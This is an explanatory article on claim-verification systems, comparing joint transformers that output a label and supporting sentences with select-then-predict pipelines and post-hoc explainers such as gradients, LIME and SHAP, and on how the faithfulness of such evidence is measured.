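# Predicting a label and its supporting evidence with one transformer, or adding a separate explainer

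## What is being compared, and what makes evidence faithful?

In automated claim verification, a program receives a claim and a text and decides whether the text supports the claim, refutes it, or leaves it open. Many systems also return the sentences behind the decision, so that a fact-checker or a doctor can read a few lines instead of the whole document. Some produce both outputs with one neural network. Others use one model to make the decision and a separate component, run before or after it, to pick the sentences. Researchers face the same choice when a program judges whether a film review is positive or whether an answer to a reading question is correct, and many of the experiments use those tasks.

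Take the claim "Ibuprofen worsens COVID-19 symptoms", which Wadden, Lo and colleagues (2021), in *MULTIVERS*, use as their opening example. It comes from HealthVer, a dataset that pairs claims about the pandemic with research abstracts. The abstract here belongs to a short journal article, *COVID-19 and Avoiding Ibuprofen. How Good Is the Evidence?* (2020). The correct label is REFUTES, and the marked sentence is the last one, which concludes that "there is no supporting evidence to discourage the use of ibuprofen". On its own this sentence does not mention COVID-19, and a reader could take it for a remark about back pain. An earlier sentence supplies the link: the virus enters cells with the help of a protein called ACE2, ibuprofen may raise ACE2 levels, and so people feared more infections or worse ones. (The label has held up. Laughey, Lodhi and colleagues (2023), in *Ibuprofen, other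 NSAIDs and COVID-19*, went through the later studies and concluded that ibuprofen and similar drugs do not worsen the disease, though the review comes partly from Reckitt, which sells ibuprofen.)

The ibuprofen abstract is not unusual. Wadden and colleagues had an annotator examine 128 claim-abstract pairs from SciFact, a similar dataset of biomedical claims. The marked sentences justified the label by themselves in 82 pairs, but only together with the rest of the abstract in the other 46 (about 36%).

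The *verifier* is the part of a system that outputs the label, usually SUPPORTS, REFUTES or NOT ENOUGH INFO. The system's *evidence*, which many papers call the "rationale", is the sentences or words it shows as support. *Gold evidence* is the sentences or words that human annotators marked as support. Most of the systems contain an *encoder*, a stack of transformer layers that turns each input token (roughly a word) into a vector. A *head* is a small output layer on top of the encoder that uses those vectors to make one kind of prediction, such as a label for the document or a score for each sentence.

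Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* that the vector at one position may carry information from any other position in the text. The vector for the last sentence of the ibuprofen abstract may therefore already contain information about COVID-19 from other sentences, so a high score on that sentence does not show that the model relied on its words alone.

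### Three designs

| Design | What the verifier reads | What the evidence component learns from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Joint model with two heads | The claim and the whole document | Gold evidence, in the same training run as the labels |
| Select-then-predict pipeline | The claim and the selected passages, nothing else of the document | Gold evidence, importance scores from another model, or only the verifier's success at the label |
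| Verifier with a post-hoc explainer | The claim and the whole document | Often nothing, because a fixed formula computes the scores; a learned explainer may use gold evidence or the verifier's outputs |

In a joint model the label head and the evidence head usually share an encoder, and training minimises the sum of their errors, so both tasks shape the encoder's weights. MultiVerS, the system of Wadden and colleagues, works this way. *NLPCC 2026 Task 10* (2026) describes another such model, which checks whether cited papers support a statement. Its encoder reads the statement together with one candidate paragraph at a time, and an evidence head scores each paragraph. A softmax function turns the scores into weights that determine how much each paragraph counts in the label prediction. These weights are always positive, so a paragraph with a low score counts for little but is never excluded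 entirely.

In a select-then-predict pipeline, a selector picks passages from the document, and the verifier receives only those passages. Jain and colleagues build such a pipeline, FRESH, in three steps. They first train an ordinary classifier on full texts and use it only to compute an importance score for each token. Next they turn the scores into a selection, for example by keeping the highest-scoring tokens up to a fixed length, and they can train a separate extractor to reproduce such selections. Finally, they train a new classifier on the selected snippets alone to predict the label. FRESH doesn't require gold evidence, although the extractor can also learn from it where it exists.

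A post-hoc explainer is applied after the verifier has been trained. *UNIREX* (Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2022) describes two common kinds of explainer that use a fixed formula. Gradient methods compute how sensitive the label's probability is to small changes in each token's vector, while perturbation methods alter or remove tokens one at a time and measure how the probability changes. Neither kind changes the verifier, so its accuracy stays the same. Training a verifier to provide evidence as well as labels may change its accuracy.

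A selector and a post-hoc explainer are both separate from the verifier and both output passages, but only the selector determines what text the verifier receives. Replacing the selector with a worse one may therefore change the label, while replacing the explainer with a worse one affects only the account of the label. In the ibuprofen case, if a selector passes on only the last sentence, the verifier must predict the label without information about what people were taking the ibuprofen for. An explainer that highlights only that sentence doesn't affect the label, but the reader can't tell from the highlight whether the verifier also used the sentence about ACE2.

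The same technique can be used in either role. FRESH, for example, can take its importance scores from a gradient method, which others use as a post-hoc explainer. Jain and colleagues do not require those scores to describe the first classifier correctly. If the scores are poor, the snippets will be poor and the last classifier will probably make more mistakes, but the snippets are still the only part of the document it reads.

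Some systems have features of both a joint model and a separate explainer. *UltraBERT-JEV* (Mohapatra, 2026) adds an evidence head to an encoder that already chooses among answer options, and keeps the encoder frozen while the new head trains. At run time this looks like a joint model, because a single pass produces both the choice and the supporting sentences. But the evidence training cannot have influenced the choice, and in that respect the head is a post-hoc explainer. In one variant of UNIREX, Chan and colleagues give the verifier and the evidence component separate encoders but optimise both in a single training run.

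### Faithfulness and plausibility

When evidence is shown next to a label, readers may assume that the label is based on it, but evidence can look good even if the model didn't rely on it. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) therefore distinguishes *faithfulness*, how accurately the evidence reflects the process by which the model reached its output, from *plausibility*, how convincing the evidence is to people. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) still builds on this distinction and adds *utility*, whether an explanation helps its user to do something.

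Jacovi and Goldberg give a made-up example of evidence that is plausible and even useful, but not faithful at all. A system highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon trust the answers with highlighted words and make better decisions, even though the highlights don't show how the system got its answers.

In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) had language models label claims and cite the supporting sentences. They then deleted the cited sentences and asked again, for several rounds. A verifier that depends on its citations should switch to NOT ENOUGH INFO once they are gone, but the models often did not. In one example, a small Llama 3 model checked the claim that Queen is a British rock band formed in London.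 After the supporting sentence was deleted, the model kept its verdict and cited a different sentence that did not support it. The original citation was plausible, but the verdict did not depend on it, presumably because the model had learned the fact in training. Keeping a verdict is not always a fault, since a document can contain a second good sentence that the model did not cite at first, but this explanation becomes less likely after several rounds of deletion.

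Evidence can also be faithful but unconvincing. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) assembled seven datasets with gold evidence and tested several systems on them, including a select-then-predict system for film reviews trained only on the positive and negative labels. Its verifier, which read only the selected words, reached a macro F1 of 0.920. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall; macro F1 averages it over the classes.) The selected passages hardly matched the ones people had marked. On a strict measure, which counts a passage as a hit only if the words it shares with a human-marked passage make up more than half of all the words the two cover, the F1 was 0.012. Token by token it was 0.322, so the selector found some of the right words, but it was never trained to choose evidence that people would find convincing.

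 Nothing had rewarded the selector, in other words, for picking passages that would persuade a reader.

Researchers often measure plausibility as overlap with gold evidence, which is easy to compute but noisy. When Wadden and colleagues had two people independently annotate 151 pairs, the annotators agreed more on the labels than on the evidence sentences. Scoring one annotator against the other gave an F1 of 89.1 out of 100 for labels and 67.4 for sentences.

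Overlap with gold evidence cannot measure faithfulness, however good the annotators are. Suppose a verifier wrongly labels the ibuprofen claim SUPPORTS because it relied on the sentence about feared infections. That sentence would be the faithful evidence, but it would score zero against the gold evidence. An explainer that displayed the gold sentence instead would score perfectly and hide the mistake. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that tests of faithfulness should not use human judgement or gold labels. Similarly, *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) planted misleading shortcuts in training data and found that training for more plausible explanations did not necessarily make models rely less on those shortcuts.

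Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any explanation is completely faithful, because explanations simplify what the model did and so lose information. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input.

### Two measures of faithfulness

Nobody can look up a model's true reasons and compare. DeYoung and colleagues instead change the input and watch the probability of the label. Write x for the full input, e for the evidence, and p for the probability that the verifier gives to the label it predicted on the full input. Then

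comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without e)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(e alone)

If the label depends on the evidence, removing the evidence should greatly lower the label's probability, so higher comprehensiveness suggests more faithful evidence. Keeping only the evidence should change the probability little, so *lower* sufficiency is better, despite the name. Either score can be negative. Negative comprehensiveness means that removing the supposed evidence made the verifier more confident in the label.

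In the ibuprofen case, with invented numbers, the verifier gives REFUTES a probability of 0.90 when its input is the claim and the full abstract. The probability is 0.35 when the marked sentence is removed and 0.85 when that sentence is the only text kept from the abstract. The claim stays in the input all three times.

comprehensiveness = 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55

sufficiency = 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05

Both results suggest that the label rested mainly on the marked sentence. But the 0.05 describes the verifier, and is only weak evidence about whether the sentence is a good justification. A careful reader who saw only that sentence would not know that it was about COVID-19. This imaginary verifier's confidence barely drops, perhaps because the claim mentions COVID-19 and the verifier treats the sentence as being about it too.

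Evidence can score well on one measure and poorly on the other. If an abstract states its finding twice, deleting one statement may barely change the probability, so comprehensiveness will be close to zero even though either statement is enough on its own. The opposite happens with a sentence that the verifier can use only in context. Deleting that sentence lowers the probability, but so does deleting everything else.

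DeYoung and colleagues compared explainers for a single verifier on FEVER, a dataset of claims checked against Wikipedia. They ranked each input's tokens by importance and averaged both measures over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens.

| Source of the importance scores | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LIME | 0.212 | 0.014 |
| Gradients | 0.059 | 0.136 |
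| Attention weights | 0.037 | 0.122 |
| Random scores | 0.034 | 0.122 |

LIME, which fits a simple model to the verifier's outputs on altered copies of the input, clearly did best. Attention weights, which the network uses internally to mix information between tokens, did about as well as random numbers. A random baseline is useful in any such table because the scores depend on the verifier and on how much text counts as evidence. For instance, using the whole document as evidence gives a perfect sufficiency of zero, so a fair comparison needs evidence of similar length.

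Both measures have weaknesses. Sun notes that a text with pieces missing may look unlike anything in the verifier's training data, and *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows that different measures can rank the same explanations differently. DeYoung and colleagues do not apply either measure to select-then-predict systems. They treat these systems as faithful by construction, because the verifier can use only the selected part of the document, and report only the overlap with gold evidence. Jacovi and Goldberg, however, hold that a model that is supposed to be interpretable by design has to pass the same tests as any other.

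## How does one transformer learn to give both a label and its evidence?

Wadden and colleagues built MultiVerS to check scientific claims. It takes a claim together with the title and abstract of one paper. In a single pass, one encoder produces a label for the claim and a score for each sentence, and a few fixed rules use the scores to select the evidence shown to the reader. Two systems from 2020 connect the same parts differently, and these differences determine whether the label can depend on sentences the reader never sees.

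### From claim to label in MultiVerS

The program first joins the claim, the title and the sentences of the abstract into one sequence. It puts a start token at the beginning and a separator token after the claim, the title and each sentence. The network collects information about the whole text at the start token and about each sentence at the separator that follows it.

The encoder then computes a vector for every token. Common encoders such as BERT and RoBERTa accept at most 512 tokens, and 27% of the claim-abstract pairs in SciFact are longer than that, so Wadden and colleagues use Longformer, an encoder for long documents. In an ordinary transformer, attention lets every token draw on every other token, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. Longformer reduces the computation by limiting most tokens to their neighbours. A few chosen tokens have *global attention*: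 they draw on the whole sequence, and every other token draws on them. In MultiVerS these are the start token, every token of the claim and all the separators. In the ibuprofen abstract, the separator after the last sentence can therefore draw directly on the sentence about ACE2, however far apart they are.

Two heads sit on top of the transformer. The label head uses only the vector of the start token and outputs a probability for each of SUPPORTS, REFUTES and NOT ENOUGH INFO. The evidence head applies the same weights to the vector of the separator after each sentence and outputs the probability that the sentence is evidence. Neither head receives the other's output.

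In training, each head incurs a cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer. A confident correct answer costs almost nothing and a confident wrong one costs a lot. Training minimises

L = L_label + λ · L_rationale

where L_rationale is the loss of the evidence head and λ sets its weight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ibuprofen abstract had only three sentences, and that midway through training the label head gives REFUTES a probability of 0.70. The evidence head gives the gold sentence 0.60 and the other two 0.10 and 0.20. The label loss is −ln 0.70 = 0.36. The evidence loss, averaged over the sentences, is (0.51 + 0.11 + 0.22) / 3 = 0.28. Wadden and colleagues set λ to 15, after informally trying 1, 5 and 15, so the total is 0.36 + 15 × 0.28 = 4.56. Each head learns only from its own loss, but both losses change the encoder, and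 this is the only way that one task affects the other during training.

Because the heads work side by side, they can contradict each other. The label head may favour REFUTES while the evidence head rejects every sentence. MultiVerS removes such contradictions with rules that it applies after both heads have finished:

1. Output the label with the highest probability.
2. If that label is NOT ENOUGH INFO, output no evidence.
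3. Otherwise, output every sentence with an evidence probability above 0.5.
4. If no sentence reaches 0.5, output the one with the highest probability.

The rules guarantee that the output looks coherent, but they can hide low evidence scores. Under the last rule, a sentence that the evidence head gives a 0.08 probability of being evidence appears beside the label exactly as one with 0.98 would. A developer who wanted to warn readers would have to display the scores as well.

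The rules are easy to leave out by accident. *NLPCC 2026 Task 10* describes a contest entry modelled on MultiVerS. The contest required an empty evidence list for any paper labelled irrelevant to the claim, but the entry returned three paragraphs for every paper.

### Training on labels alone

Marking evidence sentences in biomedical abstracts takes trained experts, but labeling whole abstracts can take almost no work, because many papers state their finding in the title. Wadden and colleagues treat a title such as "Vitamin B6 supplementation increases immune responses in critically ill patients" as a claim that the abstract supports. To make refuted claims, they delete the negation from titles that contain one, so "smoking does not cause cancer" would become "smoking causes cancer". This gave them 58,370 claims with labels but no gold evidence from PubMedQA, a collection of biomedical abstracts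 and questions.

For these examples they set λ to zero, so the loss is just L_label. Training can proceed because the label head makes its prediction without using evidence, gold or predicted. Such an example doesn't update the evidence head's weights, but it does change the encoder beneath it, so a long run of label-only examples could leave the evidence head receiving vectors unlike those it was trained on. Wadden and colleagues shuffle the PubMedQA examples together with two datasets that include gold evidence, which presumably limits the problem.

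A system whose label model receives only selected sentences can't train directly on examples without marked evidence, because the label model would have no input. To train such systems on the same data, Wadden and colleagues substituted the one to three sentences most similar to the title for the missing evidence. When they tested this method on three datasets with gold evidence, the sentence it ranked first was a gold sentence only 43 to 49% of the time.

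Pruthi, Dhingra and colleagues (2020), in *Weakly- and Semi-supervised Evidence Extraction*, had already put the difference into probabilities. Write x for the document, y for the label and e for the evidence. A system can extract first and then classify:

p(y, e | x) = p(e | x) · p(y | e)

or classify first and then extract:

p(y, e | x) = p(y | x) · p(e | y, x)

The second line holds for any probabilities. The first assumes that once the evidence is known, the rest of the document adds nothing about the label. This fails for the ibuprofen abstract, because its gold sentence doesn't mention COVID-19. Supervised training of the first line also needs gold evidence for every document, since both factors contain e. In the second line, p(y | x) doesn't contain e, so every labelled document can train it. Pruthi and colleagues had 25,000 film reviews with labels for training but only 1,200 with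 marked evidence, and their classify-first model could learn from all of them.

### ParagraphJoint: only selected sentences reach the label layer

Li, Burns and Peng (2020), in *A Paragraph-level Multi-task Learning Model for Scientific Fact-Verification*, connected the two tasks in series. Their model, usually called ParagraphJoint, also encodes the claim and the whole abstract together, using RoBERTa. It represents each sentence as a learned weighted average of the sentence's token vectors. An evidence layer then gives each sentence a probability of being evidence. Only the vectors of sentences that score above one half go to the label layer, which combines them into a single vector and uses it to predict the label.

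An abstract may contain no sentence that passes. Li and colleagues therefore put a dummy sentence, such as a lone "@", at the start of every abstract. When no other sentence passes, the label layer receives the dummy's vector and should learn to output NOT ENOUGH INFO. They also add a rule that forces this label whenever the evidence layer selects nothing.

The series connection causes trouble early in training. At that stage the evidence layer selects more or less at random, and the label layer would have to learn from the wrong sentences. Li and colleagues deal with this through *scheduled sampling*. The label layer starts out with the gold sentences and receives the predicted ones more and more often. The probability that it receives the predicted ones is

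p = sin(π/2 × (epoch − 1) / (total epochs − 1))

where an epoch is one pass through the training data. In a run of five epochs this gives 0, 0.38, 0.71, 0.92 and 1. By the end the label layer trains on the same kind of input that it will have in use, mistakes included. The method needs gold sentences to begin with, which is why Wadden and colleagues count the need for gold evidence on every training example as a drawback of ParagraphJoint.

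The loss is again a weighted sum, with a weight of 6 on the evidence part. But each sentence is either kept or dropped at a cut-off of one half, so a small change in its score usually doesn't affect the label prediction. Going by the model's equations, the label loss therefore cannot adjust the evidence layer's own weights, which are trained only on gold evidence. It can only adjust the encoder and the sentence vectors, through the sentences that passed the cut-off.

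The model in *NLPCC 2026 Task 10* has no such cut-off. It uses its evidence scores to weight the paragraphs, and also to weight the provisional label predictions that one of its layers makes for each paragraph. A slightly higher score for one paragraph slightly changes what the label head receives, so the label loss also trains the scores. Training can therefore raise the scores of paragraphs that help predict the label as well as those that annotators marked. These two goals can conflict when the paragraph most useful to the network is not the one a person would choose.

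Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Abstract, Rationale, Stance*, kept ParagraphJoint's cut-off and sampling schedule and added a third task, judging whether an abstract is relevant to the claim. The relevance part has its own attention weights over the sentences, and an extra term in the loss penalises the model when these weights differ from the evidence layer's outputs. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the two match and conclude that the relevance part is easy to interpret. The example is weak support for this, because the penalty had trained the two to match.

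### The cross-stitch model: two tasks with adjustable sharing

Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Fact Checking Explanations*, used political claims from PolitiFact, a website that rates claims on a six-point scale from "true" to "pants on fire". Their model takes a claim and the fact-checkers' article about it, which averages 39 sentences, and returns a rating and four sentences that explain the rating. Nobody had marked evidence in the articles, but most end with a short justification of the rating. The researchers removed this justification from the input and used the four remaining sentences that best matched its wording as gold evidence. These sentences are a substitute for human annotation, and a sentence can share much of the justification's wording without being the reason for the rating.

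In MultiVerS the two tasks share the encoder and nothing above it. Atanasova and colleagues let them exchange information above the encoder too. Each task has two small hidden vectors, one intended for information specific to the task and one for information useful to both. A *cross-stitch layer* mixes the vectors of the two tasks. With h_E from the explanation side and h_F from the fact-checking side, it computes

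new h_E = α_EE · h_E + α_EF · h_F

new h_F = α_FE · h_E + α_FF · h_F

The model learns the four α values along with its other parameters, so its designers don't have to decide in advance how much the tasks should share. If α_EF and α_FE went to zero, the tasks would share only the encoder. If α_FE grew to the size of α_FF, the rating would draw on both sides about equally. A second set of learned weights, β, merges each task's two mixed vectors into one, and the final layers predict the evidence sentences and the rating from the merged vectors.

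The parts of the model that predict the rating and the evidence exchange only hidden vectors. The model doesn't use the predicted rating to select evidence or the selected sentences to predict the rating, and no rule reconciles the two at the end. It returns the four highest-scoring sentences whatever the rating is.

Atanasova and colleagues weight the explanation loss at 0.9 and the rating loss at 0.1, while MultiVerS gives its evidence loss a weight of 15 and ParagraphJoint uses 6. These large weights probably compensate for differences in the size of the losses, rather than showing that researchers care far more about evidence than about labels. Atanasova and colleagues report that the best weights brought the two losses to roughly the same size. Most sentences in a document are not evidence, so an evidence head can keep its average loss low by giving nearly every sentence a low score,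 and without a large weight its errors would have little effect on training. The weights aren't comparable across systems, since the size of a loss depends on how the program averages it. The *NLPCC 2026 Task 10* model gives both losses a weight of one.

### Which output depends on which?

| Model | What the label is computed from | How the label affects the evidence | If the two outputs conflict |
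| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MultiVerS | The start token's vector, which draws on the whole text | Through the decoding rules only | The label stands and the evidence changes |
| ParagraphJoint | The vectors of the selected sentences | It doesn't | With no sentence selected, the label becomes NOT ENOUGH INFO |
| Cross-stitch model | Mixed vectors that draw on the whole article | It doesn't, though the two sides share hidden vectors | No rule applies |
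| Pruthi and colleagues' model | The whole text | Through learned weights that differ by label | No rule applies |

Suppose the vectors in an abstract clearly indicate REFUTES, but the highest evidence probability of any sentence is 0.3. MultiVerS outputs REFUTES and shows that sentence, while ParagraphJoint outputs NOT ENOUGH INFO. A fact-checker who wants a lead to follow up may prefer MultiVerS's output, but one who publishes the output without reading the abstract should prefer ParagraphJoint's.

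The label determines whether MultiVerS shows any evidence sentences, but it doesn't affect their scores. Wadden and colleagues describe the evidence as conditioned on the label, but it is only weakly conditioned. If the label head wrongly chose SUPPORTS for the ibuprofen claim, the system would show the same sentences as it would for REFUTES.

The model of Pruthi and colleagues has an evidence layer with a separate set of weights for each label, so it can mark different evidence in the same review depending on the label. The word "brilliant", for example, can count towards evidence when the label is positive and against it when the label is negative. In one of their examples, a favourable review first reports other critics' view that the film is "unfunny and dreadfully boring", only to disagree with it. The model marks that view under the negative label and "an enjoyable movie and a good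 time" under the positive label.

Pruthi and colleagues regard this as an advantage because a user who doubts the label can compare the best evidence for each side. But if the system shows evidence only for the label it chose, a wrong label will come with sentences picked to fit it. A reader of MultiVerS who saw SUPPORTS next to "there is no supporting evidence to discourage the use of ibuprofen" would have a better chance of noticing the error. Pruthi and colleagues offer their evidence only as a way for people to check the label quickly, not as an account of how the model reached it.

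The evidence head that Mohapatra added to a frozen encoder is also conditioned on the chosen answer. It combines each document token's vector with the vector of the chosen answer option. In training the head always receives the correct option, but in use it receives the encoder's choice, so when that choice is wrong, it searches for evidence supporting the wrong answer.

### Selecting vectors is weaker than selecting text

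ParagraphJoint's label can draw on text outside the sentences it shows, though it appears not to. VerT5erini, a stricter system from the same period, prevents this by using two language models. The first selects sentences, and the second predicts the label from only the claim and the words of those sentences.

ParagraphJoint selects sentences after the encoder has run. If it selects only the last sentence of the ibuprofen abstract, the label layer receives one vector, but that vector may already contain the content of the ACE2 sentence. The added context helps accuracy, but it also means that the label may be partly based on sentences that weren't selected.

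Training may even encourage this. The label loss reaches the encoder through the vectors of the selected sentences, so if a discarded sentence helps to predict the label, the encoder can lower the loss by putting information from it into a selected sentence's vector. The dummy sentence is a single meaningless character, but the encoder processes it together with the abstract, so its vector could in principle contain enough information to predict SUPPORTS. The model is prevented from using it that way by a rule that forces NOT ENOUGH INFO when the evidence layer selects nothing, but no similar rule limits what a real sentence's vector may contain.

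MultiVerS and the cross-stitch model don't restrict the label to the evidence they select. They predict the evidence as a second output from the same encoding, so their structure gives no reason to assume that the label depends on it. ParagraphJoint's structure gives a little more reason, because a sentence's own vector can reach the label layer directly only if the sentence is selected, but far less than the model's layout suggests.

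### What has replaced these encoders

Newer encoders still follow the pattern set by the designs of 2020 to 2022. The entry in *NLPCC 2026 Task 10* came second in its track using DeBERTa, a successor to BERT, without prompting any large language model. The length limit that led Wadden and colleagues to Longformer has mostly gone. *UltraBERT* (Park, Lee and Kang, 2026) presents an encoder that accepts 32,000 tokens, enough for many full papers, and Mohapatra's evidence head runs on it. Park and colleagues note that encoders are still much cheaper to run than large language models and, after training on a well-defined task, often match far larger models.

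Many researchers now verify claims with general language models that generate written answers. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) notes that these models can process a claim and its evidence without a classifier trained for each setting. *SciClaims* (2025) describes one such system that, without training on the task, labelled claims more accurately than a fine-tuned MultiVerS.

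*SciRIFF* (Wadden, Shi and colleagues, 2024), which has the same lead author as MultiVerS, also turned SciFact into a writing task. The prompt contains a claim and an abstract and asks for a structured answer with two fields, first the verdict and then a list of evidence sentences copied word for word. If the verdict is "not enough information", the list should be empty.

Writing the verdict before the evidence keeps the classify-first order of MultiVerS and strengthens it. A language model writes from left to right, so every word of the evidence can depend on the verdict, much as the evidence depends on the label in the model of Pruthi and colleagues. The verdict can still draw on the whole abstract. The same network produces both fields by predicting one token after another, so there are no longer two heads or a λ.

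*SciRIFF* offers weaker guarantees than MultiVerS, however. MultiVerS can only select sentences that exist, and its code clears the evidence whenever the label is NOT ENOUGH INFO. In *SciRIFF* both requirements are instructions in a prompt, and a model may misquote a sentence or list evidence when it should list none. Wadden, Shi and colleagues inspected outputs by hand and found that Llama 2, one of the older models they tested, often failed to produce the required structure at all.

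## How does an explainer added afterwards work, and what can it miss?

The evidence heads of MultiVerS and ParagraphJoint work because researchers trained them together with the label head. Many verifiers output only a label, and their operators may be unable or unwilling to retrain them. A post-hoc explainer produces evidence for such a verifier without changing its accuracy. A developer can also replace the explainer without testing the labels again.

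But a wrong explanation never causes a wrong label, so someone who monitors only the verifier's accuracy won't notice the mistake.

### Deleting one sentence at a time

Suppose an abstract about the ibuprofen claim consisted of three invented sentences:

- A: Ibuprofen may raise levels of ACE2, the protein that lets the virus into cells.
- B: Patients with COVID-19 who took ibuprofen did no worse than those who did not.
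- C: Ibuprofen does not appear to make COVID-19 more severe.

The verifier gives REFUTES a probability of 0.90 with the full abstract, 0.80 with only one of sentences B and C, and 0.10 with no abstract. Including sentence A never changes the probability.

The simplest explainer deletes each sentence in turn and measures the change:

score(s) = p(x) − p(x without s)

This is the comprehensiveness of a single sentence. Scoring every sentence in an abstract of n sentences takes n + 1 passes through the verifier, or four here. A scores 0, while B and C score 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10 each. The ranking is right, but the scores add up to 0.20, whereas the abstract raised the probability by 0.80. If B and C had each been enough on their own for the full 0.90, both would have scored 0.

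### Gradients and integrated gradients

A gradient method scores tokens without deleting any. It uses one forward pass and one backward pass to compute how quickly the label's probability changes as each number in each token's input vector changes. A token's vector has hundreds of numbers, so the program must combine their gradients into one score, for example by taking the length of the gradient vector. A common variant, input × gradient, first multiplies each gradient by the corresponding input number. A sentence's score is the sum of its token scores.

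A gradient describes only the effect of very small changes, which can be misleading. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 its gradient is zero, although moving x from 0 to 2 changed the output by 1. When a verifier gives its label a probability close to 1, its output can be similarly flat, and the words that raised the probability may have tiny gradients.

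Their remedy, *integrated gradients*, starts from a neutral baseline x′, for text usually a row of zero vectors, and moves in a straight line to the real input x. It averages the gradients along the way:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i dα

Here F is the label's probability and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is correct. In practice the program approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient computations.

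The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. Completeness doesn't guarantee that this total is divided correctly among the words, because other paths from x′ to x give scores with the same total but can divide it differently. The points along the path are also mixtures of word vectors and zeros, which don't correspond to any text the verifier has processed.

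### LIME and SHAP

Both LIME and SHAP run the verifier on many altered copies of the input and need only its outputs. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) introduced LIME, which works in four steps:

1. Make copies of the input with random pieces missing.
2. Run the verifier on every copy.
3. Give each copy a weight π that shrinks as the copy becomes less similar to the original.
4. Fit a linear function g(z) = w₀ + Σ w_i z_i, where z_i is 1 if piece i is present and 0 if not, by minimising Σ π(z) × (p(z) − g(z))².

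The weights w_i are the explanation. The invented abstract has only eight possible copies. If each missing sentence halves a copy's weight, the fit gives A a score of 0 and B and C 0.30 each, with w₀ at about 0.37. Together with w₀, the scores add up to 0.97 rather than the verifier's 0.90, because a straight line can't match a verifier when the second good sentence adds less than the first. The scores also depend on how the copies are weighted. B and C would get 0.40 each if all copies had equal weight, and 0.10 each, the same as from deletion, if nearly all the weight were on the copies closest to the original.

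*Why Should I Trust You?* tested explainers on small product-review classifiers that could use at most ten words for any prediction, so the researchers knew which words each explainer should find. LIME found more than 90% of them. Removing words one at a time did much worse on decision trees, because removing a single word often didn't change the prediction. These classifiers were far simpler than a transformer, and the researchers acknowledge that if a model is highly non-linear even near the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation.

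SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, replaces LIME's hand-picked weights with a rule from game theory. Imagine adding the sentences to an empty abstract one by one, in every possible order, and recording how much each raises the probability. A sentence's Shapley value is its average contribution:

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ p(S with i) − p(S) ]

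where S runs over all sets of sentences that don't include i. In half of the orders B comes before C and adds 0.70. In the other half it comes after C and adds 0.10. Its value is therefore 0.40, and so is C's. Together they account for the full rise of 0.80.

Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values satisfy three conditions at once: the scores add up to the output, an absent feature scores zero, and a feature's score never falls when a change to the model makes that feature's contribution larger. They also found the weights that make LIME's linear fit return these values. But an exact computation for n sentences takes 2ⁿ passes through the model, which is 8 for three sentences and more than a million for twenty. Kernel SHAP, their practical version, therefore fits the linear model to a sample of the possible copies of the input with sentences removed.

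Sampling makes the scores noisy. Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, ran Kernel SHAP several times on the same BERT classifier and restaurant reviews, changing only the random seed. With 200 samples per review, two runs shared about one of their top five words on average. With 8,000 samples they shared 3.7, but each explanation took two minutes on a data-centre GPU. Longer texts gave less stable rankings. Scoring sentences instead of words helps a lot, because eight sentences have only 256 possible combinations.

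| Method | Passes through the verifier per explanation | Access needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deletion | n + 1 | Outputs |
| Gradient | 1 forward and 1 backward | Weights |
| Integrated gradients | 20 to 300 forward and backward | Weights |
| LIME | One per altered copy, often hundreds or thousands | Outputs |
| Exact SHAP | 2ⁿ | Outputs |
| Kernel SHAP | One per sampled copy, typically 25 to 2,000 | Outputs |

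The methods can disagree even without noise, because they define importance differently. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two inputs. When the first input rises from 0 to 1 and the second from 0 to 3, the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients attributes the whole rise to the first input, the limiting one, while Shapley values assign half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer somewhat subjective. A claim that needs two pieces of evidence, one weak and one strong, raises the same problem.

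Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey such methods in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and conclude that all of them rely on assumptions. For instance, each method must define what it means for a word to be absent. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Two conflicting rankings can't both be right answers to the same question, but they may be answers to different questions.

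### Explainers that learn

Yang and colleagues avoided the repeated passes by training a second model to predict the scores. They computed Shapley values for a set of training texts with a slower but more stable sampling method, then trained a BERT model with a linear layer on top to predict these values, minimising the squared error. The trained explainer takes less than 50 milliseconds per text, about one-sixtieth of the time Kernel SHAP needs with 200 samples, and always returns the same scores for the same text.

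Most of the computation moves into training. Yang and colleagues found 5,000 training texts sufficient, but computing the reference scores for that many reviews would take one GPU more than ten days, at roughly three minutes per review. Each new verifier needs its own training set. *Selective Explanations* (2024) describes a lighter version for large language models, in which a linear function turns the model's vector for each token into a score. *PLEX* (2025) also computes scores from a language model's vectors, without using altered copies of the text at explanation time.

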